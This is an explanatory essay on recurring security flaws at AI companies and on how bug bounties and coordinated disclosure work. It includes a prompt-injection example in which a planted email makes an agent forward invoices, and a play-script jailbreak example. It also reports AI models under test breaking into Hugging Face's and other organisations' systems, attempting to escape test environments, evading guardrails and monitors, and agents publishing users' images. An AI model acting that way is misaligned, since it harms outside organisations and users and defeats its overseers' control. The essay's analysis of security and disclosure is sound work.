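# Recurring security flaws at AI companies, and what a healthy bug-bounty and disclosure programme looks like

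## How a flaw in an AI company's platform is found, reported and fixed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that someone could use to read private data, alter data or stop the system working. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), a standard that two international standards bodies publish jointly, modern software is so complex that nobody can practically produce it without vulnerabilities. AI companies run chatbots, coding tools and automated assistants on top of ordinary websites and databases, and outside researchers keep finding serious flaws in all of these. Some observers take the findings as proof of weak security, while others take them as proof that people are looking for flaws, reporting them and getting them fixed. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of where the flaws are and what happens to them between discovery and publication.

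### The four layers of a platform

An AI company's platform is built on ordinary web and login systems, including accounts, billing, stored conversations and the servers behind them. These systems can have the same kinds of flaws as those at any online business. For example, the code might check that a visitor has logged in but not that the conversation they request is theirs, so changing a number in the web address opens a stranger's chat.

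The next layer is agents, programs in which a model takes actions as well as writing text, and the outside accounts that users connect to them, such as mailboxes and code repositories. The typical flaw here is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads and the model follows it as if the user had written it. For example, an attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads that email with the others and forwards the invoices. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the user has already given the agent access to the mail.

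AI companies also publish tools and protocols for others to use, such as coding assistants that developers install on their own machines and shared formats for connecting a model to other services. Suppose a coding assistant opens a project folder and runs a start-up command stored there before asking whether the user trusts the folder. A developer who downloads and opens a stranger's project would then run the stranger's command. The company may fix the tool in an afternoon, but each developer's copy keeps the flaw until they update it.

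The top layer is the model's own behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. For example, a user might ask for a play script in which a character explains how to make a poison, and receive the recipe as dialogue. The user has not entered a server or read another person's data, and companies disagree over whether to treat such a case as a security flaw.

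### Flaws, exploits and incidents

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, often a short piece of code. An incident is an event in which someone enters or misuses a system, or the system leaks data. In the coding-assistant case, the vulnerability is the missing question, and the exploit is a project folder containing a hostile command. An incident occurs when a developer opens that folder and the command steals the passwords stored on the machine. A researcher who tests the folder on her own computer has found a vulnerability and built an exploit, but has not caused an incident.

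ISO/IEC define a vulnerability as behaviour that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy", so a product can be vulnerable even if its code runs as the programmers intended. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, uses much the same wording. Under those rules, unsafe default settings should generally count as vulnerabilities too.

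### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose that a researcher, Ines, discovers the coding-assistant flaw. She first looks up the company's rules, which set out the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw that the company lets people test and report. The rules may also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow them in good faith. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends both in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide it wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The guide also advises companies to limit researchers to the least exploitation needed to confirm a flaw. Ines therefore builds a harmless folder whose command opens the calculator, and tries it on her own machine.

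She then writes only to the company. This begins coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner of a flawed system privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs it and when. Ines's report summarises the flaw, includes the folder as proof and estimates the damage an attacker could do. If the company never answered, she could ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to act as go-between.

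The company then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing so within two or three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for three in its policy on numbering vulnerabilities. CISA also advises companies to keep vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

The company then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real and new, how severe it is and who must fix it. An analyst opens Ines's folder on a clean machine, sees the calculator appear, searches earlier reports for the same flaw and passes the case to the team that maintains the tool. Other reports stop at this stage. Some, as CERT/CC notes, are too vague to reproduce, and some describe problems the company already knows about or is about to fix.

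To rank the flaw against others, the analyst scores it from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4.0, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The base score depends on fixed traits of the flaw. *Prioritizing patching*, an explanation of CVSS by the security company Sophos, lists several: the privileges an attacker needs, whether a victim has to do something, and the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems. Ines's flaw scores in the high band. It requires no privileges, but a victim has to open the folder, after which the attacker can do whatever the developer can do on that machine.

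CVSS "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, published by the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The base score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what a particular organisation keeps on the affected machines. CVSS has separate metrics for both, but the database's staff do not assess them. They also assume the worst when a company withholds details, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10.0 regardless of its severity.

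Meanwhile the developers change the tool so that it asks before it runs anything. CISA recommends letting the researcher check the fix, and looking for other flaws of the same class. To find those, the developers need to know the root cause, which is the mistake or design choice that produced the flaw and may produce others like it. Here the root cause is that the tool acts on a folder's contents before the user has approved them. If the tool also loads plug-ins from the folder at start-up, an attacker could still exploit those after a fix that covers only the start-up command.

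Once the fix is ready, the company publishes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a unique number for one known vulnerability. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them software makers, assign the numbers, and OpenAI does so for its own products. A record must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the flaw where the organisation can determine it. The organisation must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public.

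The numbering rules affect any count of flaws. Two flaws that developers can fix independently should get two numbers, while ten products that share one piece of vulnerable code get one number. If a protocol can be used securely, each product known to use it insecurely gets its own number. If there is no secure way to use it, one number covers all the products.

Some flaws get no CVE number. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour. The CVE Program does not let its members assign or refuse a number solely because the technology is AI or a cloud service. But its rules largely leave publication to the company when a flaw could not do significant harm and nobody outside the company has to act. Under OpenAI's policy, Ines's flaw would enter the catalogue, but the flaw that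 let someone open a stranger's chat probably would not.

Along with the record, the company publishes an advisory that tells users which versions the flaw affects, how severe it is and what to do about it. The company and the researcher agree on the publication date, within limits set by policies and some laws. CISA wants the advisory on a web page that requires no login, and suggests crediting the researcher in it.

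The company may also pay Ines. OpenAI (2023) launched its payment programme with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and used the platform Bugcrowd to manage submissions and payments.

When a company publishes a fix for a tool that people install, users still have to apply it. CERT/CC counts this as a separate phase, called deployment. Until users apply the fix, attackers can use the published advisory against them. If the flaw is on the company's own servers, one repair protects every customer at once.

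### The standards behind these steps

Two voluntary international standards describe this process. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers a company's dealings with outsiders. It calls for a company to maintain a channel for reports, track and acknowledge them, stay in touch with the reporter and publish advisories that explain the remedy. The company's public policy is only required to give a preferred means of contact. The standard recommends that the policy also state its scope, and treats legal matters and a disclosure timeline as optional. CISA's 2026 guide urges companies to include a safe harbour and time frames.

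ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the work inside the company. It requires a company to have an internal policy for investigating and repairing vulnerabilities. The policy should name who is responsible at each stage, guard against leaks before a fix exists and set a target schedule for repairs. ISO/IEC also recommend a response team to be the single point of contact for outsiders, and a process that covers all the company's products. The same process applies to flaws that the company's own staff report.

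### Who looks for flaws, and who hears about them

A disclosure programme is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that also pays for valid reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting channels at 264 AI companies and found none at 96 of them (36%). According to CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a US order on disclosure policies at federal agencies, not knowing where to send a report discourages people who want to help.

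Companies also arrange their own searches for flaws. For a penetration test, a company hires specialists, agrees with them on what they will attack and for how long, and usually receives a confidential report. An internal red team is a group of employees who attack the company's systems as an outsider would. At AI companies, the term also covers people who try to make a model produce harmful output.

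The public hears little of what these testers find. ISO/IEC 29147 covers reports from outside, not organised internal testing, and OpenAI's numbering policy covers only flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes. CISA recommends CVE numbers for flaws that companies find themselves, too. If a company does not follow that advice, its public record consists mainly of flaws found by outsiders, and may be short because the company's own testers are excellent.

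### How coordinated disclosure came about

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since its founding in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*, but for years researchers and software makers argued over whether private reporting worked. Many researchers complained that companies did not act on private reports. From 1993, the mailing list Bugtraq gave them a place to publish flaws in full, with or without a fix. They argued that users deserved to know and that only publicity made companies act. Companies replied that full disclosure showed attackers how to exploit the flaws. As early as 1995, Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its web browser. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which the company gets a private warning and the public gets the details later. ISO/IEC issued the first editions of their two standards in 2013 and 2014. Some of the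 old hostility remains. CISA complains in *Engaging Security Researchers* that organisations still sometimes meet unsolicited reports with fear and drive away the people who send them.

### What a discovery is evidence of

Calling a company's security weak is a claim about the flaws that remain in its systems and the harm they allow, whereas a discovery shows only that somebody found a flaw. Ines's report added an entry to the public record, but it also made the product safer once users had updated. Her flaw may also have been one of dozens with the same root cause, in which case it was a fair warning about the rest. According to ISO/IEC, disclosure can demonstrate that a company needs to change how it secures its software, but not that its security is completely effective. The question is how much a run of discovered flaws can reveal about the remaining flaws and the harm they could do,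 given what outsiders can learn about how people found the flaws, how the company fixed them and whether they harmed anyone first.

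## The view that recurring serious flaws show weak security

People who see recurring flaws as evidence of weak security argue that AI companies are building faster than they can secure what they build. They say that most of the flaws are of old kinds that careful engineers know how to prevent, and that new ones keep appearing after the companies have promised to do better. Small teams find the flaws quickly and cheaply, so, on this view, criminals and foreign intelligence services can too. The flaws can give attackers access to private conversations, source code and perhaps the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

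Noa Hen, co-founder of the security company Alt Security, made a version of this argument in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). On the trade-off between security and adoption, she said: "I think we as an industry are choosing adoption right now". She doesn't blame any one company or lab. Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, warn that rapid AI development "can easily outpace security controls" (quoted in SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*, 2025). Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is harsher. He told Reuters that the people across the industry who design and release these tools are not keeping up with the work of making them safe, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Finds Evidence Other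 AI Agents Escaped Containment* (2026).

### Old and avoidable flaws

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the clearest example. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of its databases without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, which programs use as passwords. A visitor could run any query and take full control of the database. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz got in touch. Computer Weekly reported the incident under the headline *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*. Wiz concluded that basic mistakes like this are often the real danger, while futuristic threats get much of the attention.

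Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has had a series of command injection flaws. These occur when a program builds a command for the computer using text from an outsider and doesn't check that text, which lets the outsider insert a command of their own. Programmers have known about this mistake, and how to prevent it, for decades.

In August 2025 the security company Check Point reported a Codex flaw much like the one Ines found. Codex would run start-up commands stored in a project folder without asking the developer first (Mill and Vanunu, *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, 2025). OpenAI fixed it in 13 days. In December the security company BeyondTrust reported that Codex also failed to check the names of branches, which are parallel versions of a code project. An attacker could hide a command in a branch name and steal the token, or short-lived digital key, that gave Codex access to a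 user's projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. One such branch name could have affected several people working on the same project, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). OpenAI released fixes in December 2025 and January 2026.

In June 2026 OpenAI received a report of another Codex flaw, which a team from Compass Security had found for the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published in September, traces the flaw to how Codex handled the arguments of commands for Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. An attacker could run code on a victim's machine, but only if the victim opened a malicious folder.

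Three times in ten months, researchers showed that material from a stranger's project could make Codex run the stranger's commands. This suggests OpenAI was fixing individual flaws without dealing with the root cause. It isn't proof, because the three attacks went through different parts of the program. After the BeyondTrust report, OpenAI also went beyond fixing the reported flaw by limiting how much a stolen token could do and for how long.

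Leaked keys are another familiar problem. In November 2025 Wiz published a study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. SecurityWeek reported that 65% of those with a presence on GitHub had leaked keys or other credentials there. Some of the keys could have exposed private models or training data. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reports that one company with 60 public code repositories had no leaks, while another with only 14 members and no public repositories did, which supports the argument that such leaks are avoidable.

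A flaw that the security company Parameter found in October 2026 fits the description less well. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of whoever opened it. The researchers confirmed that they could read a private chat and send it to an outside server. OpenAI graded the report P1 and fixed the flaw on 26 October. One of the mistakes was elementary, since a third-party mathematics library accepted messages without checking who had sent them. But the attack also needed ChatGPT's page previews, its graphs and a quirk in a YouTube service that ChatGPT trusted. Routine checks on any one of these would probably not have revealed the combination.

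### How cheaply small teams find them

Wiz found DeepSeek's database within minutes. Yuval Elbar of Alt Security told Matthews that the company's search took three days with an AI tool. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) report reaching OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours in July 2026, partly through a supplier's forum software and an image library that many other companies use. The rewards are also modest. OpenAI paid $5,000 for the shared-link flaw. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, the programmer Willison (2026) thought this a bit cheap for something so serious.

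Other searches took far more work. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, BeyondTrust's project was long and complex. The researchers had to automate the theft of a token that expired soon after it appeared. Parameter's first working attack required the victim to connect a particular app, and its next attempt failed when the researchers exported the conversation as a public link. Alt Security's three-day search followed an initial period of research by people. Teams that search for a month and find nothing seldom write about it, so published accounts make flaws look easier to find than they are.

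Even where flaws really were easy to find, the reason may be that the people looking for them have become more capable. Hen says that AI models are becoming much better at finding weaknesses and that attackers can use them to automate the work. If so, flaws are becoming easier to find in all software, including software whose makers are no more careless than before. Users are still in more danger, because security that used to be good enough may not stop these more capable attackers.

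Many of the people who call the findings alarming also sell security products or services, which is a reason to check what a flaw allowed an attacker to do before accepting a description such as Hen's "disturbing". Their commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the flaws themselves, several of which the affected companies confirmed.

### What attackers could reach, and what they did reach

The DeepSeek and shared-link flaws put private chats at risk, and the Codex flaws did the same for source code. Somebody did get in during the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those incidents exposed other things.

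In early 2023 a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker apparently did not get training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public. It also did not tell law enforcement, because executives reasoned that the hacker had not reached the systems that host the company's AI (Hollingworth, 2024, *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*). The public learned of the break-in the following year, when two people described it anonymously to The New York Times.

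Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop Chinese and other state-backed hackers from stealing its technology. The intruder who got into an OpenAI system in 2023 seemed to be a private individual, but Aschenbrenner argued that a state could have got in just as easily. OpenAI said that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined.

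In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. One member of the group was a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which took the story from Bloomberg. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's environment, and The Next Web adds that the company had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The group's access is serious if the model can do what Anthropic feared, but people can use a model without having a copy of its weights.

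The claim about valuable assets is weakest for model weights. Wiz said that leaked keys could have exposed private models, but no one has established that an outsider took a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on such a theft having already happened, because he was writing about what a capable state would try next.

### Trouble after promises to improve

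The best evidence that companies are slow to put protections in place comes from OpenAI itself. On 11 May 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in TanStack, a set of free code libraries for web developers. The code reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software.

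This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers corrupt something that their targets download and trust. OpenAI had suffered another one a month earlier. *OpenAI Confirms Breach After Supply Chain Attack Compromises Employee Devices* recounts that one of the company's automated processes downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a code library. OpenAI then sped up the rollout of new protections, but the two devices had not received them when the TanStack attack came. OpenAI acknowledges that the new settings would have prevented the download. A month is a short time to change the settings on every machine in a large company, but OpenAI already knew the danger and had the remedy.

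Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms its contractors used (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*). This was a failure to keep a safeguard running, and the report did not describe it as a break-in. It supports the critics' view mainly because it lasted so long.

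Both companies have also been slow to notice what their own models were doing. In July 2026, OpenAI learned about a week late that models it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it later conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

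Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cites experts who blamed the incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built. Both companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the released products behave. They are relevant to monitoring, though, because a company that overlooks its own models breaking into other people's systems may also overlook an intruder in its own systems.

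### The Model Context Protocol findings

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for connecting AI assistants to other software, such as a company's files or cloud account. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation in December 2025. Developers write a program called an MCP server to let assistants use their software, and Hen says almost every company now has one.

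In November 2026 Alt Security told Newsweek about dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. One, in a server from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the researchers bypass certain authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account. AWS had confirmed the flaw on 27 October, told users to upgrade and thanked Elbar for the report. Three more were in a tool that lets assistants work with code repositories, and could have exposed source code and logins, depending on how a company had set up the tool. Another, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could have exposed private networks under some settings. By late November all five flaws that Alt Security had made public had fixes, but many of the dozens it had reported privately did not. The researchers did not report any breach of Anthropic's own systems.

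Hen attributes the flaws mainly to how developers used MCP, and praises Anthropic for handing the protocol to an independent foundation. OX Security, another security company, blames the protocol's design and advertised a webinar on "Anthropic's MCP Failure". The disagreement also affects how many vulnerabilities are counted, because under the CVE Program's numbering rules the same flaws could be listed as dozens of vulnerabilities or as one.

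Hen's reading fits the AWS case, where AWS could fix its server without any change to MCP. But other servers from very capable companies have also had flaws, and this was not the first in the AWS server. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) describes an earlier one, published in March, that let users get around limits on file access. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that Anthropic had to patch its own MCP server for Git in December 2025, and that an attacker could make a Microsoft MCP server fetch any internal or external address. If Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which invented the protocol, all made mistakes in their servers, using MCP securely is at least harder than it should be. Anthropic bears some responsibility for that, though much less than it would for a hole in its own systems.

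### What Axios counted as an incident

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Mills's unnamed sources were counting times when a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around its guardrails or trying to avoid a monitor, rather than break-ins at AI companies. The count included failed attempts. Some cases came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave, and most had caused no known harm in the real world.

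Such a total also grows with the amount of testing. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where escape was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 400,000 such runs would produce about 6,000 attempts, and a company that ran half as many with the same model would record about 3,000.

Some of the episodes that OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed in the days before Mills's story were incidents in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and an Australian government website had been breached. These episodes are good reason to worry about whether companies can control their models. They are much weaker evidence about how easily outsiders can break into the companies' own servers, which is what most people would take "security incidents" to mean.

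### Incidents, reported flaws and other people's code

Apart from the model-behaviour cases, the record includes both incidents and flaws that researchers reported. The weak point was often in something another organisation made or ran.

| When | Case | Incident or reported flaw | Where the weak point was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's staff forum | Incident | OpenAI's internal messaging |
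| January 2025 | DeepSeek's open database | Reported flaw | DeepSeek's own set-up |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | Three flaws in Codex | Reported flaws | OpenAI's code |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised use of Mythos | Incident | A supplier's environment |
| May 2026 | TanStack attack on OpenAI | Incident | Outside code, and protections not yet installed |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT's shared links | Reported flaw | An outside library, and ChatGPT's use of it |
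| November 2026 | Software built on MCP | Reported flaws | Mostly the code of AWS and other makers |

The supplier cases weaken the charge that AI companies write careless code. The companies still bear some responsibility, because they choose their suppliers and decide how far a supplier's mistake can spread. For example, OpenAI loaded the mathematics library, which it had not written, into the same page as its users' signed-in accounts.

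The three incidents in the table also did less damage than the reported flaws could have done. The intruders got design details, the use of one model and some credentials that OpenAI then replaced, whereas the DeepSeek and shared-link flaws could have given an attacker very large numbers of private chats. So the case for weak security depends heavily on what might have happened, and it is stronger the more likely it was that an attacker would have found those flaws first.

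### The missing comparison

These cases have no comparison group. To show that AI companies are worse than others, someone would have to examine software companies of similar size and age with the same effort and count their flaws by the same rules. The Wiz study of leaked keys comes closest, because it checked a defined group of companies in the same way. But it had no matching group of, say, young payment companies, so it doesn't show whether 65% is unusual. The TanStack attack is even weaker evidence about AI companies in particular, because the same campaign compromised more than 170 packages in one day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, and any company whose developers downloaded them was at risk.

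The evidence for the conclusion about speed is also incomplete. Haste produces flaws, but Hen herself says that established businesses run old technology full of vulnerabilities and may need three to five years to become resilient. OpenAI's unfinished rollout is direct evidence that protection came too late, but for most of the other flaws, nobody outside the company knows whether a deadline played a part.

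Critics can answer that AI companies shouldn't be measured against the average software company. Wiz argues that they have quickly become providers of critical infrastructure and should meet the standards that apply to public cloud providers. Aschenbrenner's fear of state-backed thieves is also a reason to set the standard well above average. DeepSeek's open database fails such a standard without any need to compare it with other companies' flaws. The other cases are harder to judge this way because cloud providers have serious flaws too. AWS, one of the largest, announced two in the same MCP server within eight months.

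## The view that recurring reports show disclosure at work

The AWS advisories are also arguably a good sign, because AWS fixed what Alt Security reported and told its users. All large software has flaws, and how many become public depends on how many people are looking and whether the company welcomes their reports. Each flaw that a researcher reports and the company repairs is one fewer for attackers to use, and a company with no reports may have nobody looking. On this view, a company that takes security seriously would have a steady run of reports.

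Many of the people who argue this have something to gain from it. Kara Sprague runs HackerOne, which sells bug-bounty programmes, and Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI chose for its own programme. Microsoft and Google benefit if customers see a long list of repairs as a sign of diligence rather than carelessness. So does OpenAI, which writes that it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith". But their word isn't the only evidence, because the companies also publish relevant figures.

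### More searching, more flaws

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Its largest release before June 2026 contained 175 fixes, in October 2025. The June release contained more than 200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft patches record 200-plus vulnerabilities as AI accelerates bug discovery* (2026), and the July release contained at least 570, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

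Microsoft attributed the almost threefold increase in a month to AI tools that help people find flaws. Its *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), published in May, had already reported that AI models were finding more problems "in code we have already studied closely", mostly of well-understood kinds. The company had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix. If the criteria were the same and much of the code was old, harder searching is a likelier explanation for the rise than more careless programming.

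This is good evidence that flaw counts depend on how much effort goes into finding flaws, although outsiders can't check how many of the 570 flaws were in old code. It is less reassuring about Microsoft's security, because customers were relying on the old code while it contained those flaws, and the lower counts of earlier years didn't show how many there were.

The people searching also need to differ from one another. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague said that adding more AI models may not add much variety, especially if they were trained on similar data and examine the same targets. She also said the number of programmes accepting reports on AI systems had doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%. If both figures cover the same two years, reports per programme rose by about 60%.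 So part of the increase came from companies opening their systems to researchers. The rest could reflect harder searching, better tools or more flaws.

### Making researchers welcome

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty in 2013, has described how much the rules affect what researchers report. In *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties*, a podcast by Wittes, Moussouris and Patja (2024), she recalls that hackers used to find flaws in test versions of Internet Explorer and hold them back until the final release, because Microsoft credited researchers only in its security bulletins and didn't issue bulletins for test versions. When Microsoft offered money for flaws in the test version, the reports arrived earlier. The browser had the same flaws under both rules, but the earlier reports let Microsoft fix them before most people were using it.

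Microsoft saw a similar effect more recently, when it began paying for some flaws that its bounties had excluded, including flaws in other organisations' code that its services depend on. It received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Anyone comparing Microsoft's totals before and after the change would have to allow for those reports.

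Google started its programme in 2010 and had paid out $81.6 million by the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. These are the latest yearly figures for the two companies:

| Company | Period | Paid | Researchers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 |
| Google | 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | $17 million | 344 |
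| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | Over $20 million | 562 |

The Google figures come from the German news site heise online. Microsoft's come from Microsoft (2025) and from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), which adds that Microsoft paid for 2,531 reports in the latest year. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives report counts only for its four live hacking events, which together produced at least 384 reports.

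Google paid 45% more to 13% more people. Microsoft paid about 18% more to 63% more people, so its average payment per researcher fell from $49,000 to about $35,000. eSecurity Planet suggests that AI tools have let more people take part, often with simpler findings. Total payments also depend on the size of individual rewards, since Google pays $250,000 for some attacks on its Chrome browser. The totals show that both companies have kept paying outsiders over many years to look for flaws, but they don't reliably indicate how many flaws remain.

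A company can also become less welcoming to vulnerability reports. SecurityWeek reports that Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. If that programme receives fewer reports as a result, the drop won't mean the software has become safer. Microsoft's large bounty did not stop a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse from abandoning coordinated disclosure and publishing working exploits before the company had fixed the flaws. The researcher alleged that Microsoft had mishandled reports and withheld payments.

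### When there are few reports

The claim about silent companies is most plausible for those with no channel for reports. Piao and colleagues found no such channel at more than a third of the AI companies they examined. Ellis says in Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* that research happens "whether you invite it or not". If he is right, outsiders know of flaws at some of these companies that the companies are unaware of.

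A short list of flaws is harder to interpret when the company does invite researchers. OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, and over 4,500 people signed up. By mid-June it had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and paid an average of about $786 for each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Ellis thought the low number made sense because OpenAI was a young company with few systems exposed to the internet, unlike an old car maker that had accumulated systems through decades of acquisitions. But he also said that the programme had attracted many beginners, who weren't yet finding critical flaws. And OpenAI had excluded the behaviour of its models from the bounty, though that was what interested many of them in the company.

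Fifty flaws might mean that OpenAI was well protected, that the searchers were inexperienced, or that the rules put some problems off limits. A low count would be much better evidence of security if thousands of skilled people had searched everything. So people who hold this view can't dismiss every low count as a sign of little interest.

### What a repair achieves

Sprague argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) that an attacker never gets to exploit a flaw that a defender finds and fixes first. She also cautions that a report identifies risk without reducing it. Over the past year, teams using HackerOne cut the time they took to fix critical vulnerabilities by roughly 70%, but their backlog of unfixed critical flaws still grew because researchers were finding them even faster. Sprague has no commercial reason to advertise the growing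 backlog, so that finding is more credible than her claim that human researchers are indispensable.

Fixing a flaw also matters less if attackers would never have used it. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told CyberScoop that AI-assisted searching in 2026 "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". He meant that software makers are fixing more flaws, but few of those flaws can affect most organisations. Large totals are therefore weaker evidence for both sides, because hundreds of extra flaws may be less alarming than they sound, and fixing them may make customers only slightly safer.

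AI also makes it easier for attackers to exploit a published flaw before users install the fix. Narang told Krebs on Security that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had produced exploits for 13 of 14 known vulnerabilities that Microsoft had rated "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Customers who wait a month to install an update are therefore in more danger than they would expect from Microsoft's ratings.

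### Brockman's case for searching now

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the broadest version of the claim that everybody has flaws. He concludes in *The Defender's Window* (Brockman) that "the tech debt of every company masks significant flaws". Tech debt is the old code, shortcuts and outdated settings that a company has put off replacing. Brockman wrote the piece a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 by combining previously unknown flaws with login details leaked online.

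According to Brockman, AI will soon let attackers find flaws that have stayed hidden only because nobody had time to look for them. Defenders can use the same tools, and for a short period they have an advantage. OpenAI had given its strongest hacking capabilities only to defenders it trusted, but other companies had since released publicly downloadable models that were only a few months behind. Brockman urges companies to search their own systems for flaws before attackers catch up. In the longer run, he expects defenders to do better than they do now, because models will write safer code and help prove mathematically that programs are secure.

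Brockman tried this on his personal website, which was simple and had no obvious weak points. In about 15 minutes ChatGPT found 13 problems, including an old code library and missing settings that would have stopped strangers from forging email in his name. Fixing them took about an hour. Brockman admits that many of the 13 probably weren't exploitable on their own. We also can't infer much about a company with a security team from a personal website that nobody has checked for years. The example mainly shows how little effort it now takes to search for flaws.

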